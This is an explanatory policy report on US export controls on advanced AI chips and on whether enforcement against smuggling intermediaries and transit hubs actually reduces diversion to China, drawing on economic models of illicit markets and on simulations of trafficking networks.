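# Does action against brokers and trading hubs reduce the smuggling of controlled AI chips?

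## How controlled AI chips reach banned buyers, and who the intermediaries are

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones, mainly to slow China's military and its leading AI developers. A controlled AI chip is an advanced processor, or a server containing one, that needs a US licence to go to certain countries or buyers. Large numbers reach China without a licence, mostly through diversion, in which a company buys the chips legally and then sends them to a buyer or country for which they are not authorised.

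Diversion depends on intermediaries, meaning any party between the maker and the final user, such as resellers, brokers, front companies, freight forwarders and data-centre operators. It usually also depends on a trading hub, a country or city that goods pass through on the way somewhere else. For AI chips, the best-known hubs are Singapore and Malaysia. US enforcement targets both intermediaries and hubs. A strike is an enforcement action that removes or blocks one of them. The question is whether strikes reduce the number of chips that reach banned buyers or only reroute them.

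It is hard to tell whether action against brokers and trading hubs reduces smuggling, because such action usually leaves a public record and the trade as a whole does not. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest scheme that prosecutors have alleged involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If all of those reached China, the scheme accounted for nearly half of the low estimate but less than a tenth of the high one.

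### The controls since 2022

US rules have changed several times, and the smugglers' methods have changed with them. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began to require licences for chips above set levels of computing speed and of data exchange between chips. Nvidia's A100 and the newer H100 exceeded both, and Nvidia began to sell versions with slower links in China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later, and the restrictions then applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for the whole world. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU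 Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest changes. In April 2025 BIS also began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits. The US government lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China, including the H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, while Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, stayed off limits. On 19 November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. Until then, a company that was Singaporean or Malaysian on paper could buy the best chips without a licence.

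### From Nvidia to the Chinese buyer

A typical smuggled item is a server with eight chips, for which sellers in China asked around $300,000 in mid-2024, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market*. Nvidia designs the chips, a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, makes them, and a company such as Super Micro, Dell or Hewlett Packard Enterprise builds them into servers. The server maker, or a distributor that buys from it, sells the machine to a company in a third country. That company, often presenting itself as a data-centre operator, signs papers claiming to be the final user. A freight forwarder, the firm that books transport and handles customs documents, ships the machine to the trading hub and then out again, sometimes under a false description. In Hong Kong or on the mainland, a broker takes delivery and sells it to a start-up, a university or a data centre.

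The US case against three people linked to Super Micro follows this path closely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes charges over servers assembled in the United States. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reported that the buyer on paper was an unnamed Southeast Asian company. Prosecutors allege that this company could not have stored or used the machines it ordered, and that a network of outside brokers took most of them to China. Super Micro's co-founder, one of the three charged, has pleaded not guilty.

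Few people at the top of this chain need to know where a server will end up. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, McGuire (2026) reports the Nvidia chief executive's testimony to the Senate that December. Huang said he likely became aware around 2025 that some chips were possibly being smuggled into China, and that he could not answer for the companies Nvidia's customers resold to. His account has some merit, since a manufacturer can track its immediate customers and perhaps the next buyers, but following every product to its final user would cost too much, as Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* points out.

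Server makers and distributors see more because they collect the end-user papers, so smugglers concentrate on forging those. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a US case in which three defendants allegedly used a group chat to work out how to convince suppliers' compliance staff that the buyers were in Thailand. When one drafted a sales pitch, another allegedly replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Their orders for 750 and then 500 servers both fell through, the first because of a supplier's compliance checks, so the paperwork can stop a sale.

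A freight forwarder may be part of the scheme or may know only what is on the label, but the front company, the Chinese broker and the buyer cannot claim ignorance. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Chinese sellers have described relabelling shipments as tea or toys. A source in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* said that goods often cross several jurisdictions and change hands between front companies on the way. This hides their origin from anyone who handles only one leg of the journey.

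Yet the last two run the least legal risk. US law claims to cover a chip's first export, any reexport from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. Outside the United States, though, American agents need help from local governments, whose laws may treat the case differently. When Singapore arrested three men suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, its prosecutors charged them with fraud. Inside China, the trade is normally legal. Lawyers told the Financial Times that anyone there may receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips after paying the border tariffs, according to the text reproduced in OODA Loop's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. However, in January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly told border officials to keep out the H200, according to All About Industries' *H200 in China* (2026).

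US law also has a gap at the other end of the chain. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so a Chinese firm's American affiliate can buy controlled chips without a licence. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold such chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

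### Shell companies, cloud fronts and resellers

Before the smuggling trade had grown large, Grunewald and Aird (2023) described two ways to organise it in *AI chip smuggling into China*. In the first, smugglers set up many shell companies, which exist only on paper, and place small orders with distributors in several countries. In the second, they set up a few cloud companies that rent computing power to real customers but exist mainly to buy chips in bulk from Nvidia or server makers and ship a large share of them to China. Buying in bulk brings stricter vetting of each purchaser but is cheaper per chip. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smuggling costs would cut the computing power a dollar buys by 20 per cent in the shell-company model and 3 per cent in the cloud model, though both estimates had very wide margins of error.

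Both kinds have since turned up. In Epoch AI's tally of public allegations, two large buyers, the Super Micro defendants' customer and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power. Big schemes attract more investigators, so small traders probably carry a larger share than the tally shows.

Megaspeed illustrates how hard it may be to tell a front company from an ordinary start-up. According to C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks through public records, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singapore entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire notes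 that it had no customers and no record of running data centres at the time, and that it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Investigators have not yet established how many of its chips went to China, or what Nvidia knew.

Inside China, many separate dealers sell the chips openly. In 2024, more than 70 distributors there advertised what they said were Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that about four-fifths of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Some dealers supply state institutions. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts with companies that lacked the usual credentials.

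### Strikes, displacement and net reduction

Governments have six main ways to strike at this chain.

| Strike | Who acts | What it blocks | Example with AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Justice Department, or police in the hub | Named people and their companies | The Super Micro case |
| Entity List entry | BIS | A listed foreign party's purchases of specified US goods without a licence | Sugon, a Chinese server maker |
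| Seizure | Customs or police | Particular goods | 50 H200 chips that the US government wants forfeited, as Gerut reports |
| Shipment hold | BIS | One supplier's deliveries to one customer | The hold on Super Micro's shipments to its Southeast Asian buyer |
| Host-country permit | The hub's own government | Exports from the hub without its permission | Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 |
| Hub-wide licence requirement | BIS | Unlicensed sales to most buyers in a country | The rule of November 2026 |

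In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements, which gives trading hubs a reason to police their own exports. It can also be hard to tell when an enforcement action began. The bureau stopped Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment became public, so anyone comparing the trade before and after the arrests would date the action too late.

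Displacement is the movement of an illicit flow to another route, broker, product or method after enforcement action. Net reduction is the fall in the total flow after counting the displaced traffic. If a broker was moving 10,000 chips a year and customers find 7,000 a year elsewhere after the arrest, displacement is 70 per cent and the net reduction is 3,000 chips a year. Replacement time, the period buyers need to restore supply, also matters. Customers who replace all 10,000 but take three months to do so still have a one-time loss of about 2,500 chips. The proper comparison is with what the flow would have been without the enforcement action. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025, partly because tighter controls raised the reward, and in a growing trade the total can rise even when enforcement is effective.

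The most obvious way for smugglers to adapt is to change routes. Grunewald and Aird listed ten likely transit countries, and the November 2026 rule covers four of them. Older requirements cover some of the others, but not India, and C4ADS has already traced restricted chips through India, Vietnam and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. A shift from Malaysia to India would be route displacement, but nobody has yet documented one.

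There is better evidence that the trade moves to other companies after action against one of them. After Sugon was put on the Entity List, it formed a new company, Nettrix, to acquire Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

The H20 is the usual example of smugglers switching to another chip after a restriction, but it is weak evidence. The more powerful B200 was just becoming available, so smugglers would have wanted it anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reports that Chinese distributors were selling the B200 within weeks of the April 2025 restriction on the H20, and that demand for it soared. The clearest candidate for a change in smuggling method is Megaspeed's move to a Singapore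 owner weeks after the October 2023 rule, if investigators confirm that it was a front.

Chinese companies can also switch to remote compute, renting computing power from a data centre in another country. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that they were training models in data centres in places such as Malaysia and Thailand when BIS moved to restrict the practice. The chips never enter China, and the arrangement was generally lawful until November 2026. If developers switched from smuggled chips to remote compute, a count of smuggled chips would therefore show a net reduction even if they had lost no computing power.

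### How chips differ from drugs and rifles

Most research on displacement concerns drugs and guns. Chips differ from both, in some ways that make displacement easier and others that make it harder. Thousands of growers and laboratories can supply a drug market, and rifles come from many factories and old stockpiles. Almost every chip in the known smuggling cases was designed by Nvidia and installed in a machine from one of a few server makers. These are listed companies with compliance departments and a lot to lose, and a smuggler who loses one front company still has to get the next one past the same few sellers.

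Transporting a chip costs very little compared with what the chip is worth, so raising that cost would hardly affect the trade. One student carried six Nvidia chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, through Singapore customs for a fee of $100 per chip. Smugglers can also use their profits to replace many of the intermediaries they lose. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably netted $140 million from three reported cases, compared with $55 million a year for BIS export enforcement.

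Chips also become outdated quickly. A rifle works for decades, whereas an AI developer with two-year-old chips is at a disadvantage against rivals with new ones. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and that roughly half of those smuggled a year later were Blackwells. Buyers have to return to the legal supply chain for each generation, and a delay of some months hurts them more than it would hurt an arms dealer. However, chips smuggled before an enforcement action keep working after it, whereas drugs are used up.

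Finally, smuggled servers need a building, a large supply of electricity, cooling and people who can repair them. Nvidia says it doesn't service or support diverted systems, which should make large installations harder to run. But DigiTimes' *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* reports that vendors in China were offering testing and after-sales support for smuggled B200s by mid-2025.

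## What economic models predict when a broker or route is removed

Economists developed most of their theory of smuggling by studying the drug trade, and the theory centres on price. Action against smugglers makes smuggling riskier or more expensive, so smugglers charge more and buyers buy less. How much less they buy depends partly on the buyers and partly on how easily smugglers can replace lost brokers and goods.

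### Enforcement as a tax

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the basic argument in *Risks and Prices* (1986). Drug dealers want to make a profit, so they raise their prices to cover seized goods and to compensate themselves for the risk of prison or violence. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010), Caulkins and Reuter use this to explain why most of the earnings in the drug trade go to people at the bottom. A street dealer spreads the risk of arrest over a few grams, whereas an importer spreads it over a large shipment. For the same reason, Reuter and Kleiman expected that raising the risks to importers would have little effect on the retail price.

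The same arithmetic applies to chips. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志) into the resale of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chip, quotes an industry employee who said the more regular channels require orders of at least 128 servers. Suppose a broker wants an extra $1 million to accept a higher risk of prison. Spread over 128 servers, that is about $7,800 each, or 1.4 per cent of a server's US price of roughly $550,000. If the broker sold only one server, the extra $1 million would nearly triple its price. Fear of arrest should therefore raise small traders' prices much more than bulk traders' prices.

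Losing the goods costs a bulk trader far more. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, give the expected cost of delivering one unit as (c + A + πF) / (1 − π). Here c is the ordinary cost of the good, A the extra cost of avoiding detection, π the chance of getting caught and F the money value of the punishment per unit. If smugglers lose only the goods when they are caught, and t stands for all handling costs, the break-even price is

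p = (c + t) / (1 − π)

Suppose a server costs $300,000 to buy and $30,000 to handle, with a 10 per cent chance of loss. Ten servers cost the smuggler $3.3 million and nine arrive, so each must sell for about $366,700 to break even. If the chance of loss rises to 20 per cent, only eight arrive and the break-even price is $412,500, 12.5 per cent higher. With a punishment worth $300,000 for each server lost, the break-even price would rise by 22 per cent, from $400,000 to $487,500. The same ten-point rise in risk has a larger effect when the risk is already high, so going from 40 to 50 per cent raises the break-even price by 20 per cent even without the punishment.

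Seizures hurt chip smuggling more than drug trafficking in one respect. According to Caulkins and Reuter, drug prices in source countries are only 1 to 2 per cent of retail prices in rich ones, so a trafficker who loses a shipment early in its journey can replace it cheaply. A chip smuggler has by that point already paid close to the full US price.

### Inelastic demand and scarce supply

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each one per cent rise in price. Becker and colleagues put it at about −0.5 for drugs. At that elasticity, a 12.5 per cent price rise would cut the number of servers delivered by about 6 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent at an elasticity of −2.

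Elasticity also determines whether enforcement raises or lowers buyers' total spending. In the example, spending rises by 6 per cent when the elasticity is −0.5 and falls by 11 per cent when it is −2. In a competitive market, smugglers spend what they take in on goods, transport, bribes and labour. So when demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement draws more money and people into smuggling even as deliveries fall. Becker and colleagues add that smugglers who escape capture earn more when punishment increases, because the market price rises to cover the losses of those who are caught.

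Suppose smugglers deliver 1,000 servers a year while losing 10 per cent of shipments. They have to buy 1,111, because 111 are lost. Now suppose the risk of loss doubles.

| Market after the risk doubles to 20 per cent | Price | Servers bought | Servers lost | Servers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity −0.5, smugglers can buy as many as they like | +12.5% | 1,179 | 236 | 943 |
| Elasticity −2, smugglers can buy as many as they like | +12.5% | 988 | 198 | 790 |
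| Elasticity −0.5, smugglers can buy only 1,111 | +27% | 1,111 | 222 | 889 |

With inelastic demand and plentiful supply, seizures more than double but buyers receive only 57 fewer servers, because smugglers buy extra servers to replace those they lose. An agency that judged its work by seizures would greatly overestimate its effect. If smugglers cannot get extra servers, deliveries fall by 11 per cent instead of 6. Buyers then bid against each other for the remaining servers, so the price rises by more than the added risk would justify, and the surplus goes to whoever has servers to sell.

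Becker and colleagues conclude that if demand is inelastic and society puts any positive value on people using the good, the best level of enforcement is zero, even if enforcement costs the government nothing. Enforcement reduces consumption but raises the cost of supplying the good. This conclusion doesn't transfer directly to export controls, because the US government regards the use of these chips by China's military as a harm, and Becker and colleagues accept that enforcement can be worthwhile when the value of consumption is negative. Their point that enforcement raises the cost of supply still holds.

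Penalties on buyers work differently in their model. Fear of punishment raises a buyer's total cost, but smugglers receive none of the increase, so both sales and smugglers' revenue fall. Something like this already affects chips. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions.

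### Displacement and replacement time

A higher chance of loss affects every shipment. A strike on one broker or route leaves the others working, and buyers can move to them. The effect on the total flow is then

net reduction = gross removal × (1 − share displaced)

The share of smuggling that moves to another method when one is closed depends largely on the cost of the next-best method. Grunewald and Aird roughly estimate that buyers lose 3 per cent of their computing power per dollar by using cloud companies and 20 per cent by using shell companies. If all smuggling ran through cloud companies and enforcement closed every one, buyers could turn to shell companies and pay about 21 per cent more for the same computing power. They would buy about 9 per cent less if the price elasticity of demand were −0.5 and 32 per cent less if it were −2, so between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the trade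 would move to shell companies. The price would not rise further unless shell companies ran short of capacity. Closing a route would therefore do little to reduce smuggling when buyers have several alternatives at a similar cost.

Even complete displacement takes time. If a route carries 1,000 chips a month and takes four months to replace, its users lose 4,000 chips, a third of a year's supply. If the new routes carry only three-quarters as much, users lose 6,000 chips in the first year, half their supply, and 3,000 in each later year. If the new routes carry as much as the old one, a single removal does not reduce supply in later years. Repeating the removal every year would then keep the yearly loss at a third, and repeating it every six months would raise the loss to two-thirds. These figures assume that buyers never make up the lost chips. If they order extra chips once supply resumes,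 the removal only delays their purchases.

Delivery times give a rough idea of how long replacement takes. 财经杂志 reported that in early August 2026 a supplier quoted 8 to 12 weeks to bring a B300 server to Shenzhen, and a contract a month later specified 4 to 8 weeks. Those times are for working channels. A smuggler who has lost a front company must also set up another and get it past a supplier's checks, so replacement probably takes longer.

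### Free entry by new brokers

If anyone can become a broker, arresting one reduces supply and pushes the price above the break-even level. The profit attracts newcomers until the price falls back. The arrest has not changed what a server costs, how much it costs to move or how likely the next broker is to lose it, so the formula gives the same price as before and buyers purchase the same quantity. An arrest has a lasting effect only if it persuades other brokers that their own risk has risen, or if the person arrested had something newcomers can't get.

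The history of drug enforcement fits this account better than the idea that enforcement acts like a simple tax. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a US cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet cocaine's price was only a quarter as high. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices at any level of the trade. Prohibition itself still keeps prices far above those of a legal market. Caulkins and Reuter consider the tax argument sound on average and in the long run, but stress that markets can spend long periods away from equilibrium. They also suspect that enforcement is better at stopping a mass market from forming than at shrinking one that already exists.

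Anyone can enter the lower end of the chip trade. 财经杂志 described restaurant owners, gold dealers, Bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners rushing into B300 dealing in 2026. One broker heard that an owner of B300s was staying at a hotel in Shenzhen, went there and found 40 or 50 people waiting, all of them middlemen with no servers to sell. After two months he had not closed a deal. Arresting those middlemen would have had almost no effect on the number of chips entering China.

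Entry is much harder higher up the supply chain. According to Taiwanese prosecutors, who charged nine people in August 2026, a buyer of high-end Nvidia servers must be on Nvidia's whitelist and sign an end-use statement, and an order of eight or more servers triggers a site inspection. A front company that has passed these checks, or an insider who can get others through them, takes time to replace. Simple price models miss this difference because they treat all brokers as interchangeable, but network simulations can represent it.

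A lasting cut in the flow therefore requires that buyers have few other routes or products to turn to, that the lost intermediary is slow to replace, and that demand is elastic enough for a higher price to drive buyers away. Smugglers must also be unable to buy more goods to cover their losses. Action against companies with access to Nvidia's official supply chain comes closer to meeting these conditions than action against Shenzhen dealers.

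### What buyers in China pay

Mark-ups on smuggled chips were modest until 2026. GZERO Media's 2024 report *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cited a Financial Times finding that Nvidia's high-end chips were cheaper to use through Chinese data centres than in the United States. In 2025 an industry executive told The Economist that banned chips sold for 30 to 50 per cent above the normal price.

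Prices then rose very fast. The quotes below come from Pan and colleagues; 财经杂志; Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*; and 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese report that relays the South China Morning Post.

| Date | Price in China of a server with eight B300s | Multiple of the US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
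| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
| December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

The multiples use a US price of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 after that. These are asking prices, and the latest may reflect very few sales because Shenzhen resellers said they had no B300 servers left.

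Risk alone cannot plausibly explain such prices. If handling costs a tenth of the US price, smugglers would have to lose four servers in every five to break even at $3 million from losses alone. If they lost one in five, the punishment would have to be worth about $9 million for each server lost. Most of the gap with the US price is more likely profit for whoever has stock, as in the example where smugglers could not buy more servers. Many new brokers have entered the market for months without bringing the price down, which also suggests that the shortage is of servers.

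The shortage has also made contracts unreliable. A broker told 财经杂志 that a server promised for 7 million yuan could be worth more than 13 million by the time it arrived. The seller could then break the contract, pay a 30 per cent penalty and still make over 3 million yuan more than by honouring it.

High prices do not prove that fewer chips are getting through. Sources told Pan and colleagues that the price jumped after the March prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder, but they also cited strong demand. Three Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December. The price in yuan rose by 75 per cent between late 2025 and April. If the price elasticity of demand was −0.5 and nothing else affected demand, the quantity sold would have fallen by about 24 per cent. If buyers also wanted 50 per cent more servers at any given price, the quantity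 sold would have grown by 13 per cent. US enforcement was not the only restriction on supply. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, linked the price rises reported in June to a customs freeze as well.

### What else buyers can use

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the elasticity of demand for smuggled chips, but buyers do switch products. James reported that servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were converting gaming cards to AI work. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Demand for any one chip is therefore more elastic than demand for Nvidia computing power as a whole. The alternatives' rising prices show that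 they are scarce too.

Renting is another option. In April a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, so the purchase price of 7 million yuan equalled about three years' rent at that rate. The US rule of November 2026 then restricted remote compute. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers were soon offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that served Chinese customers. 方 reported that B300 rents in China had risen by nearly 10 per cent since mid-November, while US rents had fallen from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. The two prices should not have moved apart if Chinese customers had easily found another way to rent abroad. However, the comparison covers only a few weeks, and US rents had been weakening anyway because supply was ample.

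Buyers can also turn to Chinese chips, though quality has limited this option. Before the price surge, SemiAnalysis reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that using Huawei chips had delayed the Chinese developer DeepSeek in training its next model, and that its models still ran mostly on Western hardware. By April 2026, some large Chinese technology companies were scrambling for Huawei chips after a new model suggested that the chips could perform very well, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have since begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed by 方. Legal imports have added little so far, with Fadilpasic (2026) describing small shipments on tightly controlled terms in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*.

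When buyers have good alternatives to smuggled chips, their demand is more elastic, so removing a broker or route reduces smuggling by more. These buyers also lose less computing power for each smuggled chip that fails to arrive. A large net reduction in smuggling can therefore set Chinese AI developers back only slightly.

### Buyers backed by a state

The model fits state-backed buyers least well, because it assumes that a higher price drives customers away. A military laboratory that needs a modest number of chips may pay almost anything. Suppose state-backed buyers take 200 of 1,000 smuggled servers and would buy the same number at any price, while commercial buyers take the other 800 with an elasticity of −2. If the price doubles, commercial purchases fall to 200 and the total falls by 60 per cent. State-backed buyers still get their 200 servers, and their share rises from a fifth to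 a half. Removing a broker or route could therefore cause a large net reduction in smuggling without reducing supply to the buyers that most worry US officials.

It is unclear how much of the smuggled supply goes to buyers who are indifferent to price. There is evidence that restricted chips reach state companies as well as universities, but state ownership doesn't by itself make a company indifferent to price. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* covers one discovery at a state company, which Nvidia played down by calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

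The destination country's government can also change smugglers' costs. As long as Beijing tolerates the trade at home, the last stretch of a chip's journey carries little risk, whatever US agencies do. When Chinese customs officers turn chips away, the risk of loss rises and so does the price, just as it would after US enforcement. Anyone who uses black-market prices to judge US enforcement has to separate its effect from that of Chinese customs.

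## Simulated attacks on trafficking networks

Network simulations can show which broker's arrest would damage an illicit trade most. Researchers represent the people in the trade as points and their dealings as links. They delete some of the points, let the others form new links under fixed rules, and check whether the trade recovers.

### Which broker to remove

In a hypothetical trade, two suppliers each sell 50 servers a month to one front company, which sells them to two dealers. Both dealers sell to the same four buyers.

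An agency could rank these three intermediaries by their number of links, which researchers call degree. The dealers would then come first, with five links each to the front company's four. If the agency instead used betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others, the front company would come first, because it lies on every route from a supplier to a buyer and each dealer lies on only half of them. The front company would also come first if the agency looked for skills that few others have, because it has passed the suppliers' checks, whereas a dealer needs little more than money and contacts.

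The table shows what happens to the flow of 100 servers a month, assuming that one dealer could handle all of them.

| Party removed | Nobody forms new links | Dealers can buy directly from suppliers | Suppliers sell only to companies that pass checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dealer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Front company | 0 | 100 | 0 until another company passes |

If dealers can buy directly, the chain even becomes shorter. The outcome also depends on spare capacity. If a remaining dealer could handle only 70 servers a month, buyers would be 30 short. If each supplier had its own front company, removing one company would still leave 50 servers a month.

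Researchers sometimes measure how connected a network remains instead of how much flows through it. *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms* (2026) lists two common measures of damage, the size of the largest group that is still connected and the average number of links separating its members. In the example, removing the front company leaves six of the remaining eight parties connected to one another, although no servers reach any of them. A finding that a network stayed connected therefore doesn't prove that goods kept moving.

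### Dutch cannabis growers

Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), summarised in Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), simulated this kind of attack on a real network. They combined Dutch police intelligence from January 2008 to January 2012 with arrest records from the same region, kept only the people involved in growing cannabis, and identified who performed each step of the business. Coordinators and the owners of growshops, which sell growing equipment, held the business together. Specialists, such as people who could tamper with a building's electricity supply, were also promising targets.

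The researchers simulated five ways of removing people. Two targeted members in influential positions, two targeted members with valuable roles or skills, and one picked members at random. After each removal, the missing person's contacts looked for a replacement through their own social network. Depending on the version of the simulation, they preferred candidates with many links, preferred those socially close to them, or chose at random.

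None of the five strategies disrupted the network, and some made it more efficient. According to the summary, the original network had been running inefficiently and had no need to change until the police forced it to reorganise. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) gives a more mechanical explanation. The repair rules tend to connect people who had been far apart, and they keep the network in one piece, so the average path between members gets shorter. Much of the network's resilience therefore comes from the assumption that a replacement can be found, and shorter paths do not necessarily mean more cannabis.

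Duijn and colleagues still saw a use for persistent enforcement. Recently established networks were easier to disrupt than old ones. Repeatedly replacing lost members also makes a network more visible, which gives the police a chance to identify the replacements. Server smugglers could be exposed in a similar way, since a replacement front company has to approach one of a few server makers or their distributors.

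Bright and colleagues (2017), in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations*, used a stricter repair rule that required a replacement to have the skill needed to complete the drug supply chain. They compared random removal with five targeted strategies, three based on members' positions in the network and two on who held money or precursor chemicals. Removing the people with the highest betweenness disrupted the network in the fewest steps. The stricter rule may explain why they were more optimistic than Duijn and colleagues, but the two teams also studied different networks.

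### NarcoLogic and cocaine routes

These studies concern people rather than places such as trading hubs. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) simulates cocaine traffic through Central America over 180 months up to 2014, using a model called NarcoLogic. In the model, two rival trafficking organisations choose which locations to use, local transport groups at those locations decide where to send each shipment, and a single interdiction force tries to seize the cocaine on the way.

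The local groups learn from seizures. In the model's baseline version, a group estimates the risk on a route as

(seizures so far + 2) / (months so far + 2.5)

Every route starts with an estimated risk of 80 per cent. The estimate falls to 14 per cent after a year without seizures and to 34 per cent after a year with three. The groups weigh this risk against profit and tend to overrate routes with unusually high payoffs. The organisations open new locations when a month's losses exceed a set share of the best profit margin, and otherwise drop the riskiest ones.

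The interdiction force can initially police 125 route segments a month. It starts with the segments where seizures look most likely, judging by remoteness, distance from the coast and length, and then favours those that have produced large seizures. Its capacity grows when it seizes more than 30 per cent of the cocaine and shrinks when it seizes less.

With these rules, the simulated traffickers first used long, direct routes to the northern countries. These routes were the most profitable but also the easiest to intercept. Seizures then pushed traffickers towards shorter, less profitable routes further south. Researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the trade in one place makes it swell in another. Shipments into a new area at first passed through one or a few locations. After seizures, traffickers split them among many smaller routes, a pattern researchers call the cockroach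 effect. Simulated traffic reached Panama between 2006 and 2008, and by 2012 growing volumes were passing through many shifting locations there.

Magliocca and colleagues compared the model's results with estimates of cocaine shipments in the US government's Consolidated Counterdrug Database. The model reproduced the southward shift and gave realistic volumes in seven of the eight areas they examined. Its ups and downs matched the database significantly in five areas, but they had used at least three of those to tune the model, so the matches there are weaker evidence. A version without the two organisations did much worse, which suggests that central coordination helps traffickers move to new routes.

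Giving the interdiction force more capacity increased the quantity of cocaine seized but did not reduce the number of active locations. Above the baseline capacity, it did not significantly increase the total value of the seizures either. In the model, a kilo of cocaine is worth $4,500 in Panama and gains $4.46 for each kilometre it travels north, so its value roughly doubles over the first 1,000 kilometres. Traffickers can therefore lose more cocaine without losing more money if they lose it early in the journey. Chip smugglers are less able to limit their losses this way, because they pay close to the full US price before the journey starts.

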